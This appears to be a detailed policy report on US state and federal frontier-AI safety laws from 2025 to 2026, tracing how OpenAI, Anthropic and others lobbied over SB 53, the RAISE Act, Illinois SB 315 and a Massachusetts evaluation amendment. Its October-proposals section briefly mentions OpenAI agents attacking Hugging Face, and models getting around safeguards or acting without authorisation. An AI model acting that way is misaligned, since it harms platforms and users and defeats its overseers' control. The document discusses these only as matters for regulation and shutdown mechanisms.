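Two of the changes went against the experts' advice. The experts had stressed independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on company size, because a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and risky model. Newsom has since signed a separate law, SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the California State Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

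It is unclear who obtained which cuts to the bill. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but Wiener's staff would not say who had asked for what. Some of the bill's sponsors defended the narrowing. In the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode said they took seriously the frontier labs' worries about trade secrets and unfair use of the whistleblower rules.

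### Where the companies stood on SB 53

Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that Wiener appealed directly to the major AI developers about his bill while also working with Newsom's office. In July 2025 he called the text a "working draft" and invited anyone with comments to contact him. He had tried something similar before SB 1047, when he texted an outline to investors and technology executives and heard almost nothing back. By 2025, however, the companies knew that a Wiener bill could reach the governor's desk.

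Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments and five days before the final vote. It had already given Wiener's office technical help. In its letter of support, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, the company said it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. It argued that the bill would make existing practices legally required, and that without such a requirement, competition might lead developers to cut back on safety work and disclosures. This position also suits Anthropic commercially, because the law requires its rivals to bear costs that it had already chosen to bear.

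SB 53 was also closer than SB 1047 to what Anthropic had wanted in 2024, when legislators refused four of its main requests. SB 53 met three of them by giving developers 15 days to report incidents, requiring no identity checks on computing customers, and omitting a catch-all clause on other grave harms. It partly met the fourth, for narrower whistleblower protection. These changes do not prove that Anthropic asked again, because every other large developer also gained from them.

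On 11 August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom without naming the bill. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to "harmonise" its rules with others by treating a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to federal testing, so it would have had little left to do in California under the proposal.

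Lehane argued that duplicate rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them, and that states lack the security expertise and access to sensitive information that serious testing requires. He was probably right about testing, but SB 53 required companies to publish their plans and results, and left California with no testing to do. The European code does not require companies to publish these in full. Transformer quotes Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who called the appeal to federal leadership disingenuous because the company had never set out coherent principles for a federal law.

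OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. SB 53 lets state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if it is at least as strict, but it does not let them accept the European code. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI said it was pleased that it created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

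Meta said nothing publicly about SB 53 until the legislature had passed it. A spokesman then told TechCrunch that the company supported balanced regulation and that the bill was "a step in that direction", though it could be better (TechCrunch, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). Google and xAI took no public position, although xAI's chief executive had backed SB 1047.

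Trade associations objected more openly. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association wrote jointly that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also feared that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the summaries of internal risks. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill outright. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists TechNet's opposition under Google's name, but that alone does not show where Google stood.

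Some of the industry's objections contradicted each other. The three associations complained that SB 53 exempted small developers, who might also build dangerous models. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz complained that it "risks squeezing out startups". Woodside answered, in Nolan's article, that the law applies only to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power, and that most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. His answer adequately addresses McCune's objection, but not the associations' concern about small developers, which the governor's own experts shared.

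### Why the companies accepted it

The narrowness of SB 53 best explains why it passed. In 2024 the largest developers had already promised to test their models and manage severe risks, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, so their promises alone cannot explain why they let SB 53 through. By September 2025 legislators had dropped the duty of care and the audits, and the highest fine was trivial for companies of their size. The industry's objections were also milder. Transformer reported that the industry now objected to paperwork, the loss of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, and mostly raised these objections in Wiener's office instead of in newspaper articles.

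Dario Amodei gave a similar explanation for Anthropic's firmer support for SB 53. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he said that the precise tests in the earlier bill, SB 1047, would have been too rigid and soon out of date. This describes SB 1047's early drafts better than its final text, which let developers write their own safety protocols and which Anthropic had thought feasible to follow. He also said that SB 53 could go further, so Anthropic, at least, could have accepted a stronger bill.

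*California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* describes a year of lobbying that replaced mandatory safety testing with "voluntary disclosure". The lobbying did happen, but the law makes disclosure compulsory. Companies still largely decide what their plans contain.

The sponsors gave more weight to companies' existing practices. Encode AI said in July that SB 53 would write the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, and so "level the playing field". Amodei told KQED that Anthropic already did what the bill required. The European code further reduced compliance costs for the companies that had signed it. Existing practice is a weaker explanation for Meta, which had not signed.

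The evidence that companies thought they could not stop SB 53 is circumstantial. Newsom had commissioned the report on which Wiener based the bill, so he would have found it awkward to veto. Before it passed, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, put its chance of becoming law at about 75 percent. That summer, the U.S. Senate had voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to block state AI laws. OpenAI asked for an easier way to comply instead of a veto, which could mean that it expected to lose or that it did not much mind the bill.

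The industry was still trying to stop state laws in general. In August, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pledged a total of $200 million to two super PACs, according to *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025), a New York Times article published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. The two companies seem to have judged that this particular bill was not worth opposing openly.

Anthropic's endorsement probably made it easier for Newsom to sign, since he could say that a leading developer wanted the law. The endorsement came too late to change the text, though the company's earlier technical help may have done so.

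### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Its sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, had kept several duties that California would soon drop. The bill barred companies from releasing unsafe models, let state officials read most of what a developer redacted from its safety plan, and required reports of incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. In late September the San Francisco Public Press suggested that the New York bill might have withstood the industry's lobbying better than California's SB 53.

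Three industry groups opposed the bill: Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in New York; the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development; and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The Future of Life Institute says that Meta opposed the bill through all three, and that a group with ties to Google argued that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. These positions are the associations' own. Anthropic did not yet support the bill either, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, had criticised it.

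The decisive negotiation took place after the vote. A New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which she signs a bill as passed and legislators then enact a second bill with the changes she wants. Hochul's opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened a veto if legislators refused. The sponsors thought her proposal weakened the bill too much, and for a time neither side would compromise.

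They settled on California's text with additions, and Hochul signed on 19 December. She wrote in her approval message that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). This lack of specificity was a fair reason to ask for clearer drafting, but it does not explain why the fines had to fall by 90 percent.

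| | As passed in June | As agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those above a threshold based on computing costs | Large developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish before releasing a model | Publish, with a detailed account of how the developer handles each risk, but not necessarily before release |
| Unsafe models | No release | A warning in the safety plan |
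| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including imminent threats | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by fees on developers |

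The change of threshold mattered because some AI developers raise billions from investors while earning little, and some Chinese developers also have fairly low revenue. City & State points out that a threshold based on computing costs would have covered both groups.

The sponsors won back substantive provisions. They kept the shorter reporting deadline, and companies must report incidents they have good reason to suspect, whereas California requires reports only of incidents that have definitely happened. The new office can write regulations and must publish a yearly report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, which was a reasonable claim in December 2025 when compared with SB 53. But some safety advocates thought the amendments had weakened the bill considerably,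 according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

The state Senate passed the amending bill 58 to 1 in January 2026, and the Assembly passed it in March. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

### Why the companies accepted the New York law

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the final law. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer said that "the combination of the Empire State with the Golden State is a big step", according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites the privacy association IAPP. By then, Hochul had already agreed to cut the text. Those cuts are a plausible reason for Anthropic's change from criticism to support, although the company may also have been more comfortable with a law modelled on one it had endorsed.

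Technology companies lobbied against New York's RAISE Act for six months, so they evidently did not think resistance was futile. The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. Gounardes accused them of trying "to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". The sponsors had an interest in making their opponents look formidable, but *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) also reports that Hochul proposed cuts to the bill after the industry lobbied, which suggests that the lobbying was worthwhile. After she signed the bill, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder spent money opposing Bores when he ran for Congress.

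The best explanation is that the final text resembled a law the companies already had to obey. Once California had enacted SB 53, large developers had to publish a safety plan and have a way to report incidents, whatever New York did. The rewritten RAISE Act added a shorter deadline, more detail and some fees, so defeating it would have gained them little. Bores told City & State that some in the industry had claimed SB 53 was "the ceiling on AI safety". New York's law went slightly further than SB 53 but was built on the same text.

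## What did the disputes between OpenAI and Anthropic change in state bills in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, but by April 2026 they were backing rival bills in Illinois. Within weeks they agreed on a different Illinois bill with yearly compliance audits. They split again in the summer, when the Massachusetts Senate voted to have outsiders assess the models themselves every four months. In October both companies asked California for stricter rules but disagreed about how to stop a dangerous model. Few clauses in these bills clearly come from one company, and some that look like a company's work had other backers too.

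### The liability shield in Illinois

Under Illinois's SB 3444, a frontier developer would not be liable if its model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. This protection applied even if the model had helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, the developer needed a public safety plan, which the bill had no means of enforcing, and must not have caused the disaster "intentionally or recklessly".

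These conditions were easy for a developer to meet. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that courts typically ignore a company's state of mind when its highly dangerous activity causes harm, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Recklessness is easier to prove, but it usually requires that a company knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. A developer that tested its model carelessly, without realising how dangerous the model was, would probably have kept its protection.

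Because the shield began at 100 casualties, victims could still have sued a careless developer over an accident that injured ten people, but not over one that killed a thousand.

OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. A liability shield can help keep the technology available, since a company that fears ruinous lawsuits may hold back useful products, but it reduces the risk of harm only if developers have to take real precautions to qualify. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in return for so little. Weil has worked with lawmakers in two other states on bills that would increase developers' liability.

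Anthropic opposed SB 3444 in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", a slight exaggeration because reckless developers would still have been liable. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had argued for holding developers responsible after a catastrophe, and SB 3444 would have removed much of that responsibility.

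Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. OpenAI's preferred bill did not deal with children.

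### How both companies came to support SB 315

Illinois eventually enacted a third bill, SB 315, which state senator Mary Edly-Allen presented on 13 May. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for it. Schweikert reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) that lawmakers had modelled it on the California and New York laws "at the urging of industry lobbyists", who wanted a "de facto" national standard.

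In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that about 1,000 state AI bills could create a patchwork of rules. At that time, it wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules. By 2026, it was supporting harmonisation, the policy of getting states to pass nearly identical laws. If several large states pass the same text, a developer can satisfy them all with one compliance programme, and Congress has a model to copy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Munis that the company hoped the state laws would "inform a national framework".

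OpenAI testified that SB 315 focused on the most capable models and the worst harms, which would leave smaller companies free to grow. Anthropic stressed "enforceable accountability". The bill followed the framework that OpenAI hoped to spread, and it gave Anthropic the outside check it wanted without shielding developers from lawsuits. Nothing public shows that the companies made a deal, and each may simply have judged the bill acceptable.

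Other parts of the industry objected to the yearly compliance audits. Ninia Linero of the trade association TechNet complained that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The complaint is partly fair, because an auditor must decide what counts as "substantial" compliance. But checking compliance is easier than judging from scratch whether a model is safe.

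The audits apply only to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called them an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. Companies with that much revenue can probably afford lawyers, but Kudon answered that $500 million would not be much money for long in such a fast-growing industry.

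Kudon also objected that the audits broke an understanding that three states would all follow "the same framework" in the first year of frontier AI laws. Illinois had departed from the other two, as he said, but OpenAI supported the bill anyway, so it evidently cared more about the common framework than about identical state laws.

The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, defended the audits as practical, saying that a working group of legislators had found both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms able to carry them out (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

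The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 the following week. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, the same maximum as in New York and three times California's.

### What each company changed in Illinois

SB 315 best fits OpenAI's stated aims in its close resemblance to the California and New York laws. But others wanted this resemblance too. Kudon described the three-state framework as a principle that "we set out at the very beginning", and Schweikert credits industry lobbyists in general.

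Schweikert attributes the late amendments to requests from Anthropic, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, Senate Republicans and the Secure AI Project, but does not say who asked for what. The amendments specified who may carry out an audit, what it must cover and how auditors must protect trade secrets. They also moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. This is apparently the audit deadline, since the Illinois Senate Democrats say the law takes effect on 1 January. Other amendments required developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, and clarified that the bill creates no new right for private citizens to sue.

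The bill's new rules on auditors' qualifications more likely came from an objection by John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, than from the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic. On 13 May, Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". The bill had the rules a week later.

The audit requirement is harder to trace. The Secure AI Project argued for it, and Anthropic praised it. When Pritzker signed the bill, Anthropic said it had been the first AI lab to support the requirement. That does not show that Anthropic proposed it, and the audits were already in the bill when the committee debated it on 13 May. Anthropic may also have helped to stop the liability shield in SB 3444, but the experts who spoke to Munis in April already thought that bill was unlikely to pass.

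### Massachusetts and the 120-day evaluation

The next dispute concerned a few sections of a large Massachusetts bill on economic development. The version that reached the Senate floor in July already required large frontier developers to have safety frameworks and let the state's Attorney General sue those that broke the rules. According to EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, the bill also created a commission to consider, among other things, whether to require third-party auditors.

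An amendment from Senator Rush went much further. The Senate adopted it, according to *Economic Development Bill*, a summary by fellow senator Will Brownsberger. The amendment's text, in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, if they are materially more capable than anything it has released, and give enough evidence for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion" about the danger.

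Outsiders would then check the developer in two separate ways.

| | Compliance audit | Independent risk evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with its duties, apart from the risk report? | How dangerous are its models, given their abilities and safeguards? |
| Frequency | Once a year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Relevant documents, including unredacted ones | Relevant documents, answers to questions, and the most capable models |
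| View of the developer's risk report | None | Whether it is adequate, and where the evaluator disagrees |
| Publication | By the developer, with permitted redactions | By the evaluator, with permitted redactions |

The evaluators would also have to assess how well the models could automate AI research, and whether that makes catastrophes more likely or harder to prevent. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that no other state had such a requirement, and that Massachusetts could not use the findings to halt a model's development.

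Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, explained the difference to Ryan by comparing the models to cars. He likened the Illinois audit to an annual inspection of the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. An evaluation does go much deeper, but the comparison makes the audit sound stricter than it is. A car inspector applies the state's standards, whereas an Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a company has followed its own. The comparison also makes the evaluation sound more disruptive than the text requires. Evaluators could study a model and question the staff, but the developer could make them work on its premises and restrict their note-taking, and would not have to take the model out of service.

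### The arguments over Massachusetts

Anthropic called the Massachusetts Senate's proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Brian Peters, the company's head of North American government affairs, defended it on 29 September at an event in Boston that Anthropic had sponsored. "AI companies should not be grading their own homework," he said, according to Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*. Peters added that the government needs the power to act when a model is unsafe. The proposal would not let the state halt such a model, so Anthropic wanted more on that point than the bill it was endorsing offered.

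At the same event, Barry Finegold, one of the senators negotiating the final bill, said that AI was really a matter for the federal government, but that states would keep stepping in until it acted.

OpenAI and Google opposed the independent model evaluations required by the Massachusetts bill. The headline of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* presents the dispute as Anthropic against its rivals, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* notes that safety groups also supported the bill. Drecksler's (2026) *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* reports that OpenAI wrote to Finegold and the negotiating committee on 18 and 19 August, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois. OpenAI later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments.

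With this request, OpenAI was recommending the Illinois law, including its yearly audits, to another state, which shows how far its preferred standard had moved in a year. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania had worried in May that modest rules would "get locked in as the long-term norm". That may still happen, but harmonisation can also spread a stricter rule once one state has adopted it and the companies have accepted it.

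OpenAI also warned that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers fear. The amendment does not make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would have to come from the work involved. At least three evaluations a year could take considerable work, especially if each type of risk needs different specialists. Fowler also argued that differing state rules do not make anyone safer: "It just means confusion." But a developer could comply with both Illinois and Massachusetts by doing everything Massachusetts requires and sending Illinois the audit. That would cost more than following one law, but the duties would not conflict.

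Google made the strongest objection. It argued that nobody has yet agreed on standards for testing models, so developers could not be sure what the results meant or whether they had complied. The amendment's timetable supports this objection, because evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027 for companies that already qualify as large developers, but the Attorney General would have a year from the law's effective date to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications. Two competent evaluators might therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. But the amendment requires evaluators to publish their methods, so outsiders could at least see why they disagreed.

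There is also a practical case for making evaluations compulsory. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes a system in which AI companies usually decide who tests their models and what the testers can see and publish. Some developers have reportedly withheld details of their models or given testers very little time. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges, but tensions soon arose over what the evaluators could publish. The Massachusetts amendment would make access and publication legal duties.

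The amendment's financial safeguards are weaker. It bars evaluators from depending financially on a developer, but if no public or pooled funding exists, the developer may pay them at market rates as long as the payment isn't tied to the result. An evaluator that hopes to be hired again four months later may still hesitate to write a damning report.

### What the House and the governor have done

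Neither the House nor Governor Maura Healey has yet accepted the evaluations. The House passed its version of the wider bill by 148 to 2 on 8 July, before the Senate adopted the amendment. On 30 July the House rejected the Senate's version, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026), and each chamber named three negotiators. The rejection covered the entire bill, including its zoning rules and science grants, so it does not show what House members think of the AI clauses.

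The negotiators were still working in mid-November and may continue until the session ends on 5 January 2027. A State House reporter told NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) that there was "no real sense of urgency", so the evaluations' start date of 1 January could pass before the bill becomes law.

Healey left AI safeguards out of her original proposal, and her office has been trying to attract AI companies to the state. Because the bill authorises spending, she can veto individual sections, according to MAPC's *Senate Ec Dev Bond Summary* (2026). She could therefore strike out the evaluations and sign the rest.

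It is unclear how much Anthropic shaped the Senate's text. The amendment resembles what the company later proposed in California, including risk reports about every six months and coverage of unusually capable internal models. Anthropic had published a policy framework in June 2026, a month before the amendment. But Anthropic could have borrowed from the amendment by October, and the public record lists Rush, not a company, as the amendment's author. None of the amendment's clauses reflects OpenAI's or Google's position. If the final bill replaces the 120-day evaluations with only a yearly audit, OpenAI's August letters will probably be part of the reason.

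Anthropic's support for state evaluations also conflicts somewhat with its work in Washington. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, has since said that Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states keep a role in setting evaluators' standards (quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

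### California's two September laws

California chose a slower approach to outside assessment than the Massachusetts Senate did. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

SB 813 lets organisations apply to the state for official status as "independent verification organisations", which assess AI systems. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. According to Gizmodo, the law also sets up a commission to write voluntary safety standards. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) describes SB 813 as mandating independent risk assessments, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that it does not require any developer to undergo one. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who must sign up by 2029, and, according to CIO Dive, sets standards for their independence,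 transparency and integrity.

California is creating a supply of evaluators before requiring anyone to use them. Connecticut is doing something similar with a pilot programme for up to five such organisations. This approach partly addresses Google's complaint about missing standards, but it leaves evaluation voluntary in the meantime. The Massachusetts amendment would instead require evaluation immediately, and would depend on enough competent evaluators becoming available.

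OpenAI endorsed both California bills, together with two others, on 9 September, when they were already on Newsom's desk. Anthropic gave Politico a statement when he signed them. Both statements came too late to change the text, although OpenAI's endorsement may have made it easier for Newsom to sign. The idea behind SB 813 came from outside the two companies; Senator Jerry McNerney's office says the law carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel.

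Some critics regard OpenAI's support for state rules as self-interested. Nair argues that the company was using state laws to build a federal framework that would favour established firms. Kimura told Fortune (2026) in August that the cost of extra staff, monitoring and committees could give companies like OpenAI a regulatory "moat" against newer competitors. That criticism does not fit SB 813 well, because start-ups can ignore the law entirely. It would matter more if California later made evaluations compulsory for smaller developers.

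### The October proposals on stopping a dangerous model

On 18 September Newsom also issued executive order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. The order set a 16 November deadline for proposals and imposed no new duties on developers. Anthropic sent its submission on 15 October, and OpenAI sent its own five days later. The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* ("Anthropic and OpenAI proposed different ways of stopping dangerous AI") describes both submissions.

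| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Independent checks of developers' safety claims, with published results | Independent technical assessments, kept separate from compliance audits |
| Timing | Risk reports at least every six months | Audits every year; technical assessments when serious risks arise |
| Stopping a model | The Attorney General asks a court to suspend it temporarily | Developers must build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises |

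The two companies' positions were closer in California than they had been in Massachusetts. OpenAI now said it supported independent technical assessment, including during a model's training and internal use. It still objected in effect to a fixed timetable, and it wanted California to develop common standards with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Anthropic proposed paying evaluators from a state-run pooled fund, which would avoid the conflict of interest that the Massachusetts text allows.

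Under Anthropic's plan, the Attorney General could ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development once an independent assessment had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. This would be most useful when a developer and an evaluator disagree. If an evaluator found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company insisted that its safeguards were adequate, a judge would decide.

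OpenAI's plan is better suited to emergencies. PYMNTS mentions an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face earlier in the year. An operator needs to stop such an attack within minutes, which is faster than a court can act. OpenAI argued that no single "kill switch" would work for every system, because an operator might have to stop training, isolate an agent, cut off its access to tools or a network, or suspend a whole service, depending on the problem. OpenAI also wanted the law to divide these duties among developers, computing providers and the businesses that use the models, according to what each controls.

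Relying on the developer is risky because it may fail to recognise a threat or have commercial reasons to play it down. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that independent oversight should examine a developer's inaction as well as its actions. A judge can order a company to stop a model but cannot supply the technical means to do so, so the two proposals would work better together. Anthropic's submission included "circuit breakers", which could contain a problem at the level of one agent, one customer or an entire model. The main disagreement was over whether the state should also be able to seek a suspension when the company does not act.

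Neither proposal solves the problem of open models. OpenAI noted that a developer cannot always shut down copies of an open model running on other people's computers. A court order to the developer would not stop those copies either.

Both companies had changed their positions since 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but in 2026 it asked California to require shutdown mechanisms. Anthropic, which had tried to narrow the state's power under that bill to act before any harm occurred, now asked for such a power, with an independent assessment as a safeguard. OpenAI's national position had changed too. In a September statement, it called for mandatory federal rules and said that meeting safety standards should take priority over faster progress in AI capabilities.

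Neither company's October proposals have become California law yet, because N-9-26 imposes no duties on developers. The most likely to become law may be their shared proposal that developers report more kinds of incidents, including cases in which a model gets around its safeguards or does something it wasn't authorized to do.

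## How have tech leaders divided over federal law and the power of states to act?

In 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state AI laws, while Anthropic lobbied against a bill that would have done so. The Senate rejected the plan, and President Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for federal safeguards. But Anthropic had drafted a bill that would have overridden parts of three state laws the company had supported. The strongest bills now before Congress would leave stricter state laws in force.

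### The moratorium of 2025

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy. In its March submission, OpenAI complained of 781 state AI bills and proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state rules. The proposal was lopsided, because developers would have escaped binding state rules without accepting binding federal ones. Google also supported preempting state laws on frontier models. Anthropic focused its submission on government testing for national security risks and on chip export controls.

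In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have blocked much more than AI safety laws, including many state rules on automated hiring, and set no federal rules in their place.

The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but its Byrd rule lets members strike clauses that have little to do with the budget. So in June the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for federal broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. A state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who later criticised Illinois's SB 3444, called the new broadband funding a "fig leaf" for getting around the rule.

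The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass the moratorium. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against it. The lobbying angered White House officials, who also complained that the company had hired several people from the Biden administration. Most technology executives were trying to win Trump's favour at the time, so Anthropic was taking a political risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the moratorium publicly.

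On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators disliked the idea less than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the effort to pass it in the Senate, had agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years. She then withdrew her support, partly to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, and Cruz, who no longer had the votes, joined the majority. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium, but so had many state officials from both parties, and Republican senators had more reason to listen to the officials.

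### Trump's executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November, through the yearly defence bill, while the White House prepared an executive order in case Congress refused. Hashim, in *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round*, called the order a legally shaky backstop that some congressional Republicans opposed, and wrote that the industry would have preferred a law. Congress passed the defence bill in December without preemption. The bill did include rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Lau and colleagues.

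Trump signed his order on 11 December. Besides threatening states' grants, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he asked White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, was the order's most prominent advocate.

The order did not stop the largest states from enacting AI laws. Eight days later Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported both. OpenAI had gone from asking for relief from state laws to endorsing new ones in nine months, though New York's law added little to California's. The White House had more success against Utah's HB 286.

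In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. AP lists its aims as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI. None of these aims concerns severe harm from advanced models.

### The original FRONTIER Act

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says a "remarkable shift" began in Washington with that announcement, especially among Trump's officials. Until then, they had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to preempt state laws (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

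On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that it covered much besides severe harm, including a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

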